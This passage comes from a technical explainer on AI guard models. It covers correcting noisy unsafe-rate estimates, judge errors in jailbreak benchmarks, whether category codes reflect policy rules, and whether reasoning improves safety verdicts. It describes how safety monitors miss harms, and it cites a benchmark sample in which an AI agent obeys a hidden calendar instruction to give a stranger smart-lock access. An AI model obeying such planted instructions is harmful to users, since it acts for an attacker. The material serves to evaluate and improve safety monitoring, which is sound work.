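When 20% of the chatbot's replies are unsafe, the false alarms and misses cancel out. The guard model overestimates the unsafe rate when the true rate is lower than this and underestimates it when the true rate is higher. It also understates progress, so if a developer cuts the true rate from 5% to 1%, a four-fifths reduction, the observed rate falls by only about a third.

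The threshold also changes the result. At a stricter threshold, with a recall of 45% and a false positive rate of 1%, the measured rate would be 3.2% for the chatbot whose true rate is 5%. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the guard model, its threshold and its policy. Policy matters because two guard models with different policies can give different verdicts even when each applies its own policy perfectly.

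Rearranging the equation gives an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 5%. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models used as judges and estimates recall and the false positive rate from a calibration set, a sample that people have labeled.

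### When the correction fails

The formula requires recall to be higher than the false positive rate, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If the two are equal, the guard model flags safe and unsafe replies at the same rate, and its count contains no information about the true rate. If they are close, the formula divides by a small number, which magnifies errors in the inputs and, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns, makes the estimate unstable.

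Even with a good guard model, the estimate can be sensitive to the false positive rate. If the developer thought this rate was 4% when it was really 5%, the formula would give a true rate of 6.25% instead of 5%. An error of one point in recall would change the result by less than a tenth of a point. When unsafe replies are rare, most of the labeling effort should therefore go into safe ones. With 200 safe replies in the calibration set, uncertainty about the false positive rate alone would give an estimate of 5% a margin of error of about 4 points. With 2,000, the margin would be a little over 1 point. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to calculate a confidence interval and how to divide the labeling effort to make the interval as narrow as possible.

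The estimate can also be negative, which is impossible for a rate, as when the observed rate is 4% and the assumed false positive rate is 5%. The true rate may be close to zero, or the assumed false positive rate may be wrong for these replies, and the developer can't tell which from the formula.

A clean report from a guard model with low recall is weak evidence that the system is safe. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model used to find failures in AI agents that carry out transactions. The model caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one setting it reported no failures at all. If a guard model with a recall of 20% and no false alarms checks 100 replies, 5 of them unsafe, it will flag nothing about a third of the time, and the formula will then give an estimated true rate of zero.

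Comparisons between chatbots have a further weakness, because the guard model may make more errors on one than on the other. Suppose chatbots A and B both give harmful responses 5% of the time. The guard model has a recall of 80% on both, but its false positive rate is 5% for A and 8% for B, perhaps because B discusses the harmful subject at length when it refuses. The observed rates are 8.75% for A and 11.6% for B. If the developer corrects both with A's error rates, the estimates become 5% for A and 8.8% for B, although the two chatbots are equally safe.

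Differences of this size are realistic. When NVIDIA tested a single guard model on three sets of material assumed to be safe, it found false positive rates of 0.1%, 3% and 6%. GLiGuard flagged the fragment "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation, and it tended to flag alarming words even when they were used innocently. A chatbot that writes crime fiction would probably trigger more of these mistakes than one that answers tax questions.

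*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes the same argument about jailbreak tests, which measure how often an attack gets a model to produce harmful output. In its example, a judge's errors raise one system's average measured rate to 60% and lower another's to 46%. This could happen even if the judge were equally accurate overall on both systems, because it could miss more harmful outputs on one and raise more false alarms on the other. Jailbreak studies rarely report the judge's error rates for each target model.

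Attacks can differ in the same way, especially if the evaluator allows repeated attempts. If an attack gets 20 tries and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them, a false positive rate of 5% would produce at least one false success 64% of the time, assuming independent errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a case where the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false positives. It recommends collecting several flagged replies for each harmful request before counting the attack as a success.

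Current benchmarks still rely on automated judges with large error rates. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its group of judges missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. By the equation above, a system that never gave an unsafe response would still show a rate of 37.9%, and one with a true rate of 10% would show 42.5%. The paper warns against treating its rates as precise, but describes the judges as stable enough to grade systems relative to one another. It adds that the judges' errors may vary between systems and attacks, which is a good reason to distrust small differences in the grades.

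A developer can have people label a random sample of each chatbot's own replies instead of borrowing error rates from another chatbot. One method takes the unsafe rate people found in the sample and adds the guard model's rate on all the replies minus its rate on the sample. Suppose people judge 5.4% of 500 sampled replies unsafe, while the guard model flags 9.2% of the sample and 8.75% of all 10,000 replies. The sample seems to contain slightly more unsafe replies than usual, so the estimate falls by 0.45 percentage points to 4.95%. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a factor chosen to reduce the uncertainty, so a poor guard model has less influence on the result. Each new chatbot needs its own human labels, but only for the 500 sampled replies rather than all 10,000.

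## Tracing a decision to a policy category

An overall unsafe rate doesn't show which harms a chatbot produces, so developers also count the category codes. They also use the codes to explain individual decisions. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aegis2.0* that guard models in products need to predict categories because the surrounding software usually has to tell the user why it blocked a request. Whether a code such as "S2" is a true reason depends on what the developer means by it.

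### What a code establishes

In the case of the forged doctor's note, the label-only guard wrote "unsafe" and "S2", the code for non-violent crimes. A developer could make three different claims about that decision:

- The model named S2.
- The verdict depended on S2, so the model would have answered "safe" if the policy had not contained that rule.
- Particular words in the reply, such as the doctor's signature, triggered the verdict.

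The code shows only that the model output S2. To find out whether the verdict depended on the S2 rule, the developer has to edit the policy and run the model again. To find out which words mattered, they have to edit the message, for example by deleting the signature.

Some of the three claims can be true while others are false. Suppose the training data contained many forged letters labeled "unsafe", and the model learned to flag anything with a letterhead and a signature. It would flag the note under almost any policy, then write S2 because that was the closest code on the list, producing the same output as a model that had applied the rule.

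Llama Guard also writes its verdict before the category code, so the code can't have affected the verdict. If the same internal computation produced both, the code is a good clue to the basis of the verdict, but the output doesn't show whether it did.

### How Llama Guard learns to follow the policy

Inan and colleagues wanted Llama Guard to consider only the categories in its input. A model trained on one fixed policy could ignore that policy and learn which messages are usually unsafe, so they altered the training examples in three ways. The table uses a shortened policy and applies each change to the reply that tells a user to steal a tiger from the zoo.

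| Change | Categories in the input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | O1 Violence and Hate, O2 Sexual Content, O3 Criminal Planning | unsafe, O3 |
| Drop some unviolated categories | Violence and Hate, Criminal Planning | unsafe, with the code for Criminal Planning |
| Drop every violated category | Violence and Hate, Sexual Content | safe |
| Shuffle the numbers | O1 Criminal Planning, O2 Violence and Hate, O3 Sexual Content | unsafe, O1 |

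Dropping the violated categories from the list makes the verdict depend on the policy, because the same reply is unsafe under one list and safe under another. If this were the only change, the model could learn that a short list means "safe". Dropping unviolated categories prevents this by producing short lists with unsafe answers. Shuffling the category numbers stops the model from memorizing that theft is always O3, so it has to look up the code in the list.

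Inan and colleagues did not report how reliably the finished model follows such changes. A developer can check this with the same edit.

### Removing the named category

In this test, the developer runs the guard model on a message with the full policy and notes the category in its output, then deletes that category from the policy and runs the model on the same message again. If the verdict depended on the category, it should change to "safe". Comparing verdict scores as well as words helps, as does deleting an unrelated category as a control, since any change to the input can move the score a little.

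The invented scores below are for the doctor's note and a reply that encourages an attack on a religious group. The threshold is 0.5.

| Policy | Doctor's note, named S2 | Call for an attack, named S1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Without S13, elections | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Without the named category | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Without S1 and S10 | not needed | 0.10 |

The result for the note is clear. The verdict on the attack barely changes when S1 is removed, because another category also covers the reply. Meta lists hate crimes under S1, violent crimes, while S10 covers hatred toward people because of their religion or other protected characteristics. Either category is enough to make the reply unsafe, so the small change doesn't show that the classifier failed to follow the policy, and the developer has to remove both. If the score had stayed high with both removed, and no remaining category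 covered the reply, the verdict would have come from patterns learned in training.

*LPG* (2026) ran this kind of test on unsafe samples, deleting only the rules that each sample violated so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, changed its verdict correctly in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialized guard model, did so in 36%. When the whole policy was deleted, all three setups mostly answered "safe". DynaGuard's verdicts therefore depended on having a policy in the input, but much less on whether that policy contained the relevant rule. With the full policy, DynaGuard had the highest F1 of the three, at 56.6%, so verdict accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

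Catch-all categories make the test harder to interpret. The original Llama Guard policy applies Criminal Planning only to content that violates none of the other categories. Suppose a developer deletes the weapons category and reruns the classifier on a message about buying an illegal gun. A person reading the remaining policy could reasonably still call the message unsafe under Criminal Planning. Llama Guard's training rule would label it "safe", because the annotators had recorded only a weapons violation. So an "unsafe" verdict after the deletion could be a sensible reading of the policy, even though it contradicts the training.

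### Changing a rule's wording

Developers change the wording of rules more often than they delete whole categories. *SingGuard* (2026) warns that guard models often learn to match surface patterns to fixed labels, so a new policy in the input may have no effect. To address this, it extends Llama Guard's method. The researchers narrow a rule, add an exemption or widen its scope, then relabel the same sample under the new wording. Some labels change and others stay the same, so the model can't learn that every edit reverses the verdict.

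Alibaba's researchers trained YuFeng-XGuard on similar edits. One of their example policies limits the medicine category to text that encourages people to buy prescription drugs through unofficial channels. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports that, in a test of newly added e-commerce rules, the model caught 84% of violations with 99% precision. On a test with widened and narrowed rules, its recall was 89% but its precision was only 65%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard showed the same pattern more strongly, with 95% recall and 52% precision. These results are consistent with the models learning new prohibitions fairly easily but still flagging content that a narrower rule now allowed, although the published results don't separate the two kinds of edit.

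*SafePyramid* (2026) tested 10 leading general-purpose models and 5 guard models that accept custom policies. It found them far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another or the policy defined a new concept. Checking each rule separately improved the results.

### Scoring one category at a time

A developer can also run Llama Guard with one category at a time, as ShieldGemma does, to get a separate score for each category. Inan and colleagues use this method to measure the model's performance by category. Unlike a category code, each score comes from a run in which the model had only one rule to apply. The scores also show whether a text breaks more than one rule, which matters for examples such as the call for an attack.

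The method takes 13 runs for the 13 categories of Llama Guard 3, but this can take less than 13 times the computation of one run with the full policy. If the conversation has 500 tokens and each category description has 60, one run with the full policy processes about 1,280 tokens. Thirteen runs with one category each process 560 tokens per run, for a total of 7,280, or 5.7 times as many. The ratio is closer to 13 if the policy contains only short category names, because each run then mostly reprocesses the conversation.

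Storing intermediate results saves little computation here. The model can reuse them only up to the first token that differs, and Llama Guard's template puts the policy before the conversation, so the model has to process the conversation again for each category. Moving the conversation to the front would fix this, but the model was not trained on that layout.

A developer can use fewer tokens by scoring the categories only for messages that the full policy has already flagged. If that is 5% of messages, the average in the example rises from 1,280 tokens per message to 1,644, or by 28%. However, this approach tells the developer nothing more about the harms that the first run missed.

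Single-category verdicts can also be less precise. On Inan and colleagues' own test prompts, 88% of Llama Guard's overall flags were correct. When the policy contained only the weapons category, the model caught 94% of the weapons prompts, but only 61% of the prompts it flagged had that label. The rest were safe or belonged to another category, so the model was not applying only the one rule it was given. A rule that refers to other rules, like the one for Criminal Planning, also loses part of its meaning when used alone.

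*AdaGuard* (2026) prompts the model to judge each numbered rule independently in a single run. The model reads the conversation only once, but has to write a longer answer. Its later judgments may also depend on its earlier ones.

### Where the category comes in the answer

The guard model in *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the verdict before the category codes, as Llama Guard does, and ends with an explanation. In this order, the verdict score covers every category in the policy.

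*DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order by putting the verdict last. Its model learned from written reasoning but doesn't write any in use. It labels the intent as normal, risky or attack, then gives a category, and then a verdict. The category can therefore affect the verdict, even when the category is wrong.

The intent label usually determines the verdict. "Risky" is defined as unsafe content without attack techniques, so once the model has written "risky", the verdict should almost always be "unsafe". In the training data, 58% of samples have the intent label "normal" and a similar share, 55%, have the verdict "safe". Adding the intent label raised the average F1 on prompts from 0.855 to 0.863, but no version of the model put the verdict first, so the experiment doesn't show whether putting the label first helped.

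This order also makes the verdict score harder to use. Suppose the model gives the intent "normal" a probability of 0.55 and "risky" 0.45. The probability of an unsafe verdict is 0.02 after "normal" and 0.95 after "risky". If the model writes "normal", the verdict score is 0.02. Across both intents, however, the probability of an unsafe verdict is 0.55 × 0.02 + 0.45 × 0.95, or about 0.44. A developer with a threshold of 0.3 would want to flag this message, but would miss it because the verdict score is below the threshold.

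YuFeng-XGuard combines the category and the verdict in one token. Its list contains 28 risk categories, such as "dw" for dangerous weapons, plus "sec" for safe content. The model picks the most relevant entry and gives any explanation afterwards. Developers can add their own categories, but each needs a single-letter code so that it remains one token. The verdict and the category can't contradict each other, but the model can name only one violation.

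### When the categories split the vote

If each category has its own token, a developer can also set a different threshold for each. They might choose 0.3 for dangerous weapons, where a miss could be very harmful, and 0.8 for financial advice, where false alarms would annoy many customers. The rule in *YuFeng-XGuard* is to take the most probable category and call the content unsafe if that category's probability reaches its threshold. If the most probable entry is "safe", the content is safe.

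The rule can fail when the model assigns a high probability to content being unsafe but not to any one category. The table shows three invented cases with a threshold of 0.5 for each category.

| Safe | Violence | Hate | Most probable | Decision | Total for unsafe categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Safe | Safe | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.44 | Violence | Safe | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | Violence | Unsafe | 0.90 |

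In the first case, "safe" is the most probable token, although the unsafe categories have a total probability of 0.60. A guard model that put the same 0.60 on a single "unsafe" token would flag the content at a threshold of 0.5. In the second case, "safe" has a probability of only 0.10, but neither unsafe category reaches 0.5. The third case has the same total unsafe probability as the second but gets the opposite decision because more of that probability is on one category.

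Lowering the threshold for violence to 0.3 would fix the second case but not the first, because the rule never checks violence when "safe" is the most probable token. Thresholds under this rule can only cancel flags that the most probable token would have raised, so a developer can't use them to flag more content.

A developer with access to the probabilities can avoid the problem by adding up those of all the unsafe categories, comparing the total with one threshold, and assigning the code of the most probable unsafe category. In the first case, the content would be unsafe with a score of 0.60, and the code would be for violence, which accounts for 58% of that total. To keep separate thresholds, the developer can check every category against its own threshold, not just the most probable one.

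The vote can split more ways when the list has more similar categories. YuFeng-XGuard lists abusive curses, threats and cyberbullying separately, and a single hostile message could fit all three. Its published tests use the same threshold for every category, so they don't show how much separate thresholds would help.

### Overlapping and missing codes

Many harms belong to more than one category. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen et al., 2026) combines nine safety datasets into a benchmark called GuardZoo, with 32,460 samples and 15 unsafe categories. About 35% of the unsafe samples have two or more categories. In one of these, an AI agent opens a calendar entry that contains a hidden instruction to give a stranger permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the agent tries to do it. The sample is labeled as agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behavior.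 A guard model that names only one category would omit at least one correct label for every sample with multiple categories.

Catch-all categories can absorb most of the data. In Llama Guard's dataset, 58% of the unsafe prompts are labeled Criminal Planning. A model that gave every unsafe prompt this label would be right more than half the time without distinguishing any harms. Ghosh and colleagues gave their annotators an "Other" category, but asked them to describe the harm in their own words. They later turned these descriptions into nine new categories, including malware, fraud and manipulation.

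Adding the new categories to the policy also raised the average F1 of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts from 0.787 to 0.803 in Ghosh and colleagues' comparison. F1 rose on three of the four tests but fell from 0.789 to 0.759 on OpenAI's moderation test set. A longer list of categories can therefore help a guard model detect some harms and make it less accurate on others.

Classifiers give no category code with a "safe" verdict, so counts of codes leave out every harm they miss, and they miss far more in some categories than in others. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that guard models had an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation on the part of its data based on Instagram's rules.

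Suppose a chatbot writes 100 hateful replies and 100 that impersonate someone, and the guard model catches 80% of the hate and 20% of the impersonation. A chart of the codes would show 80 cases of hate and 20 of impersonation, and the developer might put four times as much effort into hate. Correcting the chart requires the guard model's recall and false alarm rate for each category, and measuring these takes many more human labels than correcting the overall rate.

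### Comparing models with different policies

Category codes from different guard models often don't correspond. The original Llama Guard has one category for violence and hate, while OpenAI's moderation test set separates hate, threatening hate and violence. The test set also has categories for harassment and graphic violence, which Llama Guard's policy doesn't specifically address. Inan and colleagues use three scoring methods to deal with such differences.

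The any-category method uses the highest score among the tool's own categories as the overall unsafe score, without checking whether the category is right. One-versus-all tests a single target category and counts every item outside it as a negative, including items that are unsafe for another reason. One-versus-benign leaves out those unsafe items, so only safe items can cause false alarms.

Suppose a test set has 100 hateful messages, 100 violent ones and 800 safe ones. A guard model flags 90 of the hateful messages, 40 of the violent ones and 16 of the safe ones. If hate is the target category, the model's precision for that category depends heavily on the method.

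| Method | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any category | 130 | 16 | 89% |
| One-versus-all | 90 | 56 | 62% |
| One-versus-benign | 90 | 16 | 85% |

One-versus-benign scoring makes a classifier look better than it is because it removes the items the classifier is most likely to confuse with the target category. Inan and colleagues point this out, and use the method only for tools whose categories they can't change. They score Llama Guard with the harder one-versus-all method, and it still has a higher AUPRC than the OpenAI and Perspective tools in every category of its own test set.

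Some of those differences mostly reflect which categories a tool covers. On weapons prompts, Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.798 and the OpenAI tool's was 0.035. Random ranking would score about 0.02, since the dataset has 166 weapons prompts and 7,228 safe ones. OpenAI's tool had no weapons category at the time, which mostly explains its near-random score.

Verdicts transfer between policies better than category codes do. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard's overall AUPRC was 0.837 with its own policy and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories. Adding two to four examples for each category raised the score to 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's tool. The results for individual categories were lower, because one-versus-all scoring penalizes the model for flagging an unsafe message under the wrong category.

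### How often the codes are right

GuardZoo allows a direct comparison of verdicts and category codes. Mo and colleagues tested guard models as released, then fine-tuned them on part of the benchmark. They tested the fine-tuned models on more data from the same sources and on two sources left out of the fine-tuning, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set. The table gives F1 in percent for the verdict and the categories.

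| Guard model | Released: verdict | Released: category | Fine-tuned: verdict | Fine-tuned: category | New sources: verdict | New sources: category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 69.9 | 13.8 | 90.5 | 70.4 | 66.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 80.2 | 37.5 | 91.3 | 71.8 | 36.9 | 23.1 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 75.6 | 48.4 | 90.9 | 71.1 | 65.6 | 44.3 |

The category F1 pools all category labels on truly unsafe samples, so it falls both when the model misses a harm and when it assigns the wrong category. The verdict F1 also includes safe samples, so the gap between the two scores is only a rough measure of how much worse the category labels are than the verdicts.

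The released models scored very low mostly because the categories were unfamiliar. Llama Guard 3's score rose from 13.8 to 70.4 after fine-tuning, so it could learn the distinctions. But even the fine-tuned models scored about 20 points lower on categories than on verdicts, and they did much worse on data from new sources. If a developer writes a new list of categories, a guard model may not use the codes correctly even if its verdicts are good.

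Rare categories need separate attention because pooling gives most of the weight to common harms. GuardZoo has only 70 samples whose sole label is child abuse, compared with 2,259 for hate and harassment. Mo and colleagues also report the average of the 15 category F1s, which gives each category equal weight. This average was 3.9% for the released Llama Guard 3.

Higher figures often come from a more lenient definition of a correct code. Ghosh and colleagues report a category accuracy of 92% on OpenAI's moderation test set, but they grouped similar categories into broader themes and counted a prediction as correct if it fell under the same theme as the human label. This scoring is reasonable if one team handles every case within a theme, but it doesn't measure how often the model would give a user the right rule.

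*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) measured how often models chose the correct category of harm from 15 options, using a benchmark that includes images. Its 8-billion-parameter guard model named the right category for 76.7% of 3,900 unsafe examples, and GPT-5.4 did so for 73.3%. The guard model was right on 88% of examples of risky financial practices but only 53% of examples of false beliefs. It most often confused neighboring categories, such as by labeling unfair content as toxic or fraud as a violation of personal property.

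Evaluators also have to decide whether to count missed harms when they score policy codes. *EMBGuard* (2026), which introduced a guard model for robots, scores the type of risk only when the verdict was correct. If a guard model catches 80 of 100 unsafe items and gives the right code for 68 of them, its accuracy is 85% by this method and 68% if misses count as errors. The 85% is useful to a reviewer deciding whether to trust the code on a flagged case, while the 68% is a better measure of how well the model covers the policy. A model that caught only the 20 most obvious items and labeled them all correctly would score 100% by the first method and 20% by the second.

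Many evaluations report neither. DT-Guard and OmniGuard both learn to predict categories, but their published results score only the verdicts.

Some of the errors may be in the labels. To label GuardZoo, Mo and colleagues first asked three AI models for a verdict and a set of categories. All three agreed on both for only 62% of the samples, and people decided the rest. Where categories overlap this much, a wrong code can mean that the classifier and the annotator drew the boundary between categories differently.

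Mo and colleagues tried to improve the category codes by dividing the work among several models. In their system, RouteGuard, one model selects which of five broad domains might apply, and a small specialist model for each selected domain names the exact categories. On familiar sources, the largest version's category F1 was 72.2, barely above the 71.8 of the best single model. On new sources, it was 53.0, compared with 46.4 for Llama Guard 3. If the first model selects no domain, no specialist model checks the message, and the system labels it safe.

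## Does reasoning make the verdict more accurate?

Researchers who trained guard models with and without reasoning on nearly the same examples have reached different conclusions. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning raised the average F1 of an 8-billion-parameter model by almost 16 points, while Na found no gain on a smaller model. Most of the disagreement comes from the guards trained without reasoning, which did badly in Liu's study and well in Na's. The case for reasoning is stronger when a guard model has to apply a policy that was not in its training data.

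### How GuardReasoner learns to reason

Most datasets for training guard models contain conversations and labels but no reasoning. Liu and colleagues combined four of these datasets into a set of 127,544 examples, more than two-thirds of them from WildGuardTrain. They then gave GPT-4o the user's prompt, the response and the correct labels for each example, and had it write reasoning that led to those labels, in an average of 3.6 short steps.

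Because GPT-4o works backward from the label, it can produce a fluent argument for a wrong label. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, used the same method with DeepSeek-R1 and read 100 of its traces. Some were repetitive or far too long, and some mentioned the correct label outright. A guard model in use never sees the correct label, so a trace that cites it is a bad training example. The researchers filtered out such traces and generated new ones.

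GuardReasoner's training has two stages. In the first, the model reads a conversation and learns to write the reasoning, followed by three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Training raises the probability of the whole text:

P(reasoning and labels) = P(reasoning) × P(labels, given the reasoning)

Both probabilities on the right also depend on the conversation. The labels are only a small part of the text, so this stage mostly trains the model to write reasoning.

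The second stage trains the model on its own answers. The model labels each training example several times with random sampling, and Liu and colleagues keep the examples that it gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. For each of these, they pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, including the reasoning in both. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the correct answer more likely relative to the incorrect one.

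Suppose the model judges the forged doctor's note eight times and calls the response harmful twice. Training then favors one of the two correct answers over one of the six incorrect ones. The example also gets extra weight because most attempts failed. Weights range from 0.8 to 1.2, so the hardest examples count at most one and a half times as much as the easiest.

An example that a model gets wrong every time yields no pair from that model, so this stage mainly corrects mistakes the model makes only some of the time. To find more hard examples, Liu and colleagues also used three models trained on different parts of the data. The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner learned from about 15,000 pairs. The selection doesn't check the reasoning, so a poor argument that ends in the right labels still counts as a correct answer.

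### Where GuardReasoner gains

Liu and colleagues tested each stage on 13 test sets. The table gives F1 in percent for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Training data | Prompts | Responses | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | WildGuardTrain | 74.29 | 74.74 | 87.65 | 78.89 |
| Label-only | All four datasets | 66.13 | 79.75 | 56.57 | 67.48 |
| Reasoning, first stage | All four, with reasoning | 80.35 | 80.03 | 89.64 | 83.34 |
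| Reasoning, both stages | All four, with reasoning | 81.09 | 80.97 | 90.06 | 84.04 |

The middle two rows come closest to isolating the effect of reasoning. Average F1 rises from 67.48 to 83.34, with gains of 33 points on refusals, 14 on prompts and 0.3 on responses. About 70% of the improvement therefore comes from recognizing refusals, which isn't a safety verdict.

The refusal task also has only 13% of the test items but makes up a third of the average, because each task has equal weight. If tasks were weighted by their number of items, the gain would be about 10 points. The average of the two harm tasks alone rises by about 7 points.

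The 8-billion-parameter label-only guard trained on all four datasets scored suspiciously low. It scored 11 points lower than the same model trained on only one of them, and lower than the 1-billion-parameter model trained on all four. Liu and colleagues describe the two label-only versions as comparable, which is true of their 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models but not of the 8-billion-parameter model.

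WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model that doesn't reason first, averaged 81.96 on the same tests, only about 2 points below the finished GuardReasoner. The comparison is loose because WildGuard has a different base model, but it suggests that a label-only guard of this size can score well above 67.48.

Another rough check takes the better of the two label-only scores for each task. This gives an average of 80.56 for the 8-billion-parameter model, 2.8 points below the first reasoning stage. For each of the smaller models, the gap is about 2 points. No single label-only guard achieved these combined scores, but they show how much of the original gap depends on individual bad results.

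The second stage of training added much less than the first. It raised the average by 0.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.0 for the smallest.

### The comparison with a stronger label-only guard

Na trained two versions of the same base model, Llama 3.2 1B, on GuardReasoner's published training data. One version learned to write the reasoning and then the labels, and the other learned to write only the labels. The examples, optimizer and training schedule were the same for both. Na trained each version three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

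| Llama 3.2 1B | Liu and colleagues | Na |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning, no second stage | 81.01 | 81.35 |
| Label-only, all four datasets | 74.71 | 81.42 |

The two studies report very similar results for the reasoning guard but differ by 6.7 points on the label-only guard, which accounts for nearly all of their disagreement about whether reasoning helps.

The labels are one possible reason. Na removed the reasoning from GuardReasoner's examples, each of which carries all three labels. Liu and colleagues trained their label-only guard on the original datasets. WildGuard's developers designed their data for all three tasks, but the other datasets may have lacked refusal labels or presented them differently. This would fit the results, since adding those datasets reduced the refusal score from about 88 to 68 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 73 for the one with 3 billion and 57 for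 the one with 8 billion.

The training settings also differ. Liu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner's first stage for three passes through the data in batches of 384 examples, or about 1,000 updates. Na made one pass in batches of 16, or about 8,000 updates, with a lower learning rate. If Liu and colleagues used the same settings for their label-only guard, it may have learned too little, because each example gave it only a few tokens to learn from. Neither study separates these explanations, but training a label-only guard on Na's version of the data with Liu and colleagues' settings would help.

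Na's result rules out a gain of 6 points, but reasoning could still help or hurt by a little under a point. The standard deviation between seeds was up to 0.4 points. With three runs of each version, the uncertainty in the difference is about 0.9 points either way.

The same experiment on T5-base, an older model with 220 million parameters, gave 72.97 with reasoning and 80.02 without. Na treats this result only as supporting evidence. It may reflect a weakness of models like T5, in which an early mistake in a long output leads to more mistakes.

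LeanGuard, the small encoder that Na trained on the same labels, scored 82.90. Its design and pretraining differ from Llama's, so Na concludes only that a small label-only guard can be good enough, not that encoders are better. In the paper's conclusion, Na also extends the finding about reasoning to models with 3 billion parameters, but the comparison at that size is between GuardReasoner and LeanGuard, not between GuardReasoner and a label-only guard built on the same base model.

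Na lists other limits of the study. It tests only models that learn from written reasoning, and does not cover tool use or systems that check their own answers. It also uses standard moderation benchmarks, which may be too easy for reasoning to help much. Na expects reasoning to help more with policies that take several steps to apply, rules that combine with one another, and decisions that require looking something up.

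### A smaller gain on other base models

Sreedhar and colleagues ran a similar comparison on two other base models, using WildGuard's training data and reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows their results alongside those of the other two studies. The test sets differ between studies, so the gains are more comparable than the scores.

| Study | Base model | Label-only | Reasoning | Gain |
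|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.48 | 83.34 | 15.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 72.74 | 81.94 | 9.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 74.71 | 81.01 | 6.3 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 80.7 | 83.0 | 2.3 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 84.1 | 0.9 |
| Na | Llama 3.2 1B | 81.42 | 81.35 | −0.1 |
| Na | T5-base | 80.02 | 72.97 | −7.1 |

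Apart from T5-base, every reasoning guard scored between 81 and 84. The label-only guards ranged from 67 to 83, so the gain from reasoning depended mostly on the label-only guard's score. That makes the label-only score the first thing to check when reading a claim about reasoning.

The gain of 0.9 points was uneven across test sets. On Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning raised F1 from 72.4 to 79.3 on OpenAI's moderation test set and from 87.9 to 93.8 on XSTest responses. On the other seven test sets, the average fell slightly, from 84.1 to 83.4. Sreedhar and colleagues describe the first two sets as harder and adversarial, but Liu and colleagues list both as having no adversarial prompts. The gains may therefore not reflect better resistance to attacks.

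Differences this small are also hard to interpret because the test labels contain errors. Liu and colleagues asked three annotators to review a sample of GuardReasoner's apparent mistakes, and the corrected labels raised its average from 84.09 to 90.98. On prompts, the corrections raised GuardReasoner's F1 by 8.8 points but Llama Guard 3's by only 0.9. These gains don't show that GuardReasoner's lead over other models is larger than it first seemed, because the annotators checked only cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with the original label and could read its explanation.

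All of these F1 scores also use the models' labels as given, without a stricter threshold. Chegini and colleagues, who trained a model on GuardReasoner's data, found that reasoning can improve accuracy but reduce recall when false alarms must be rare.

### Three ways to remove reasoning

The studies in the table trained separate models with and without reasoning, which is the comparison a developer needs when deciding what kind of guard model to train. Other experiments prompt a general-purpose model to reason, or switch reasoning off in a model that learned to use it, so their results don't show which kind of trained guard model is more accurate.

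Prompting a model to reason changes only its instructions. In Liu and colleagues' tests, asking GPT-4o to think step by step raised its average F1 from 73.72 to 78.62, while GPT-4 rose only from 79.57 to 79.85. Both models declined many requests because of the harmful text in them, and Liu and colleagues counted these as "harmful" or "refusal" answers. GPT-4o declined 37% of requests on average, so some of its gain could come from answering more often rather than judging better. The result is useful to a developer who already plans to use GPT-4o, but it is weak evidence about models trained specifically to give labels.

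Switching reasoning off shows how much a trained model relies on it. A model that always reasoned in writing before its verdict during training has had no practice at answering immediately, so it may do worse than one that never learned to reason. Liu, Miao and colleagues found this loss in DT-Guard when they trained it on reasoning for every example and then turned the reasoning off.

A model can also do worse when it has to reason in an unfamiliar way. The model YuFeng-XGuard learned to give a category first and explain it afterwards. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports that when a version of the model had to explain first, its average F1 across eight groups of tests fell from 79.3 to 78.0. Alibaba's researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and categories in answers that included an explanation. After this training, the model scored 80.2 when it explained first and 79.7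 when it answered immediately.

Whether it worked better to explain first or to give the verdict first depended on the training, even though the base model and the data stayed the same. The largest change was on prompts in multiple languages, where explaining first lowered the score by 2 points before the extra training and raised it by almost 3 after it. A test that switches reasoning on or off in a finished model therefore partly measures which format the model has practiced.

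### Policies the model has not seen

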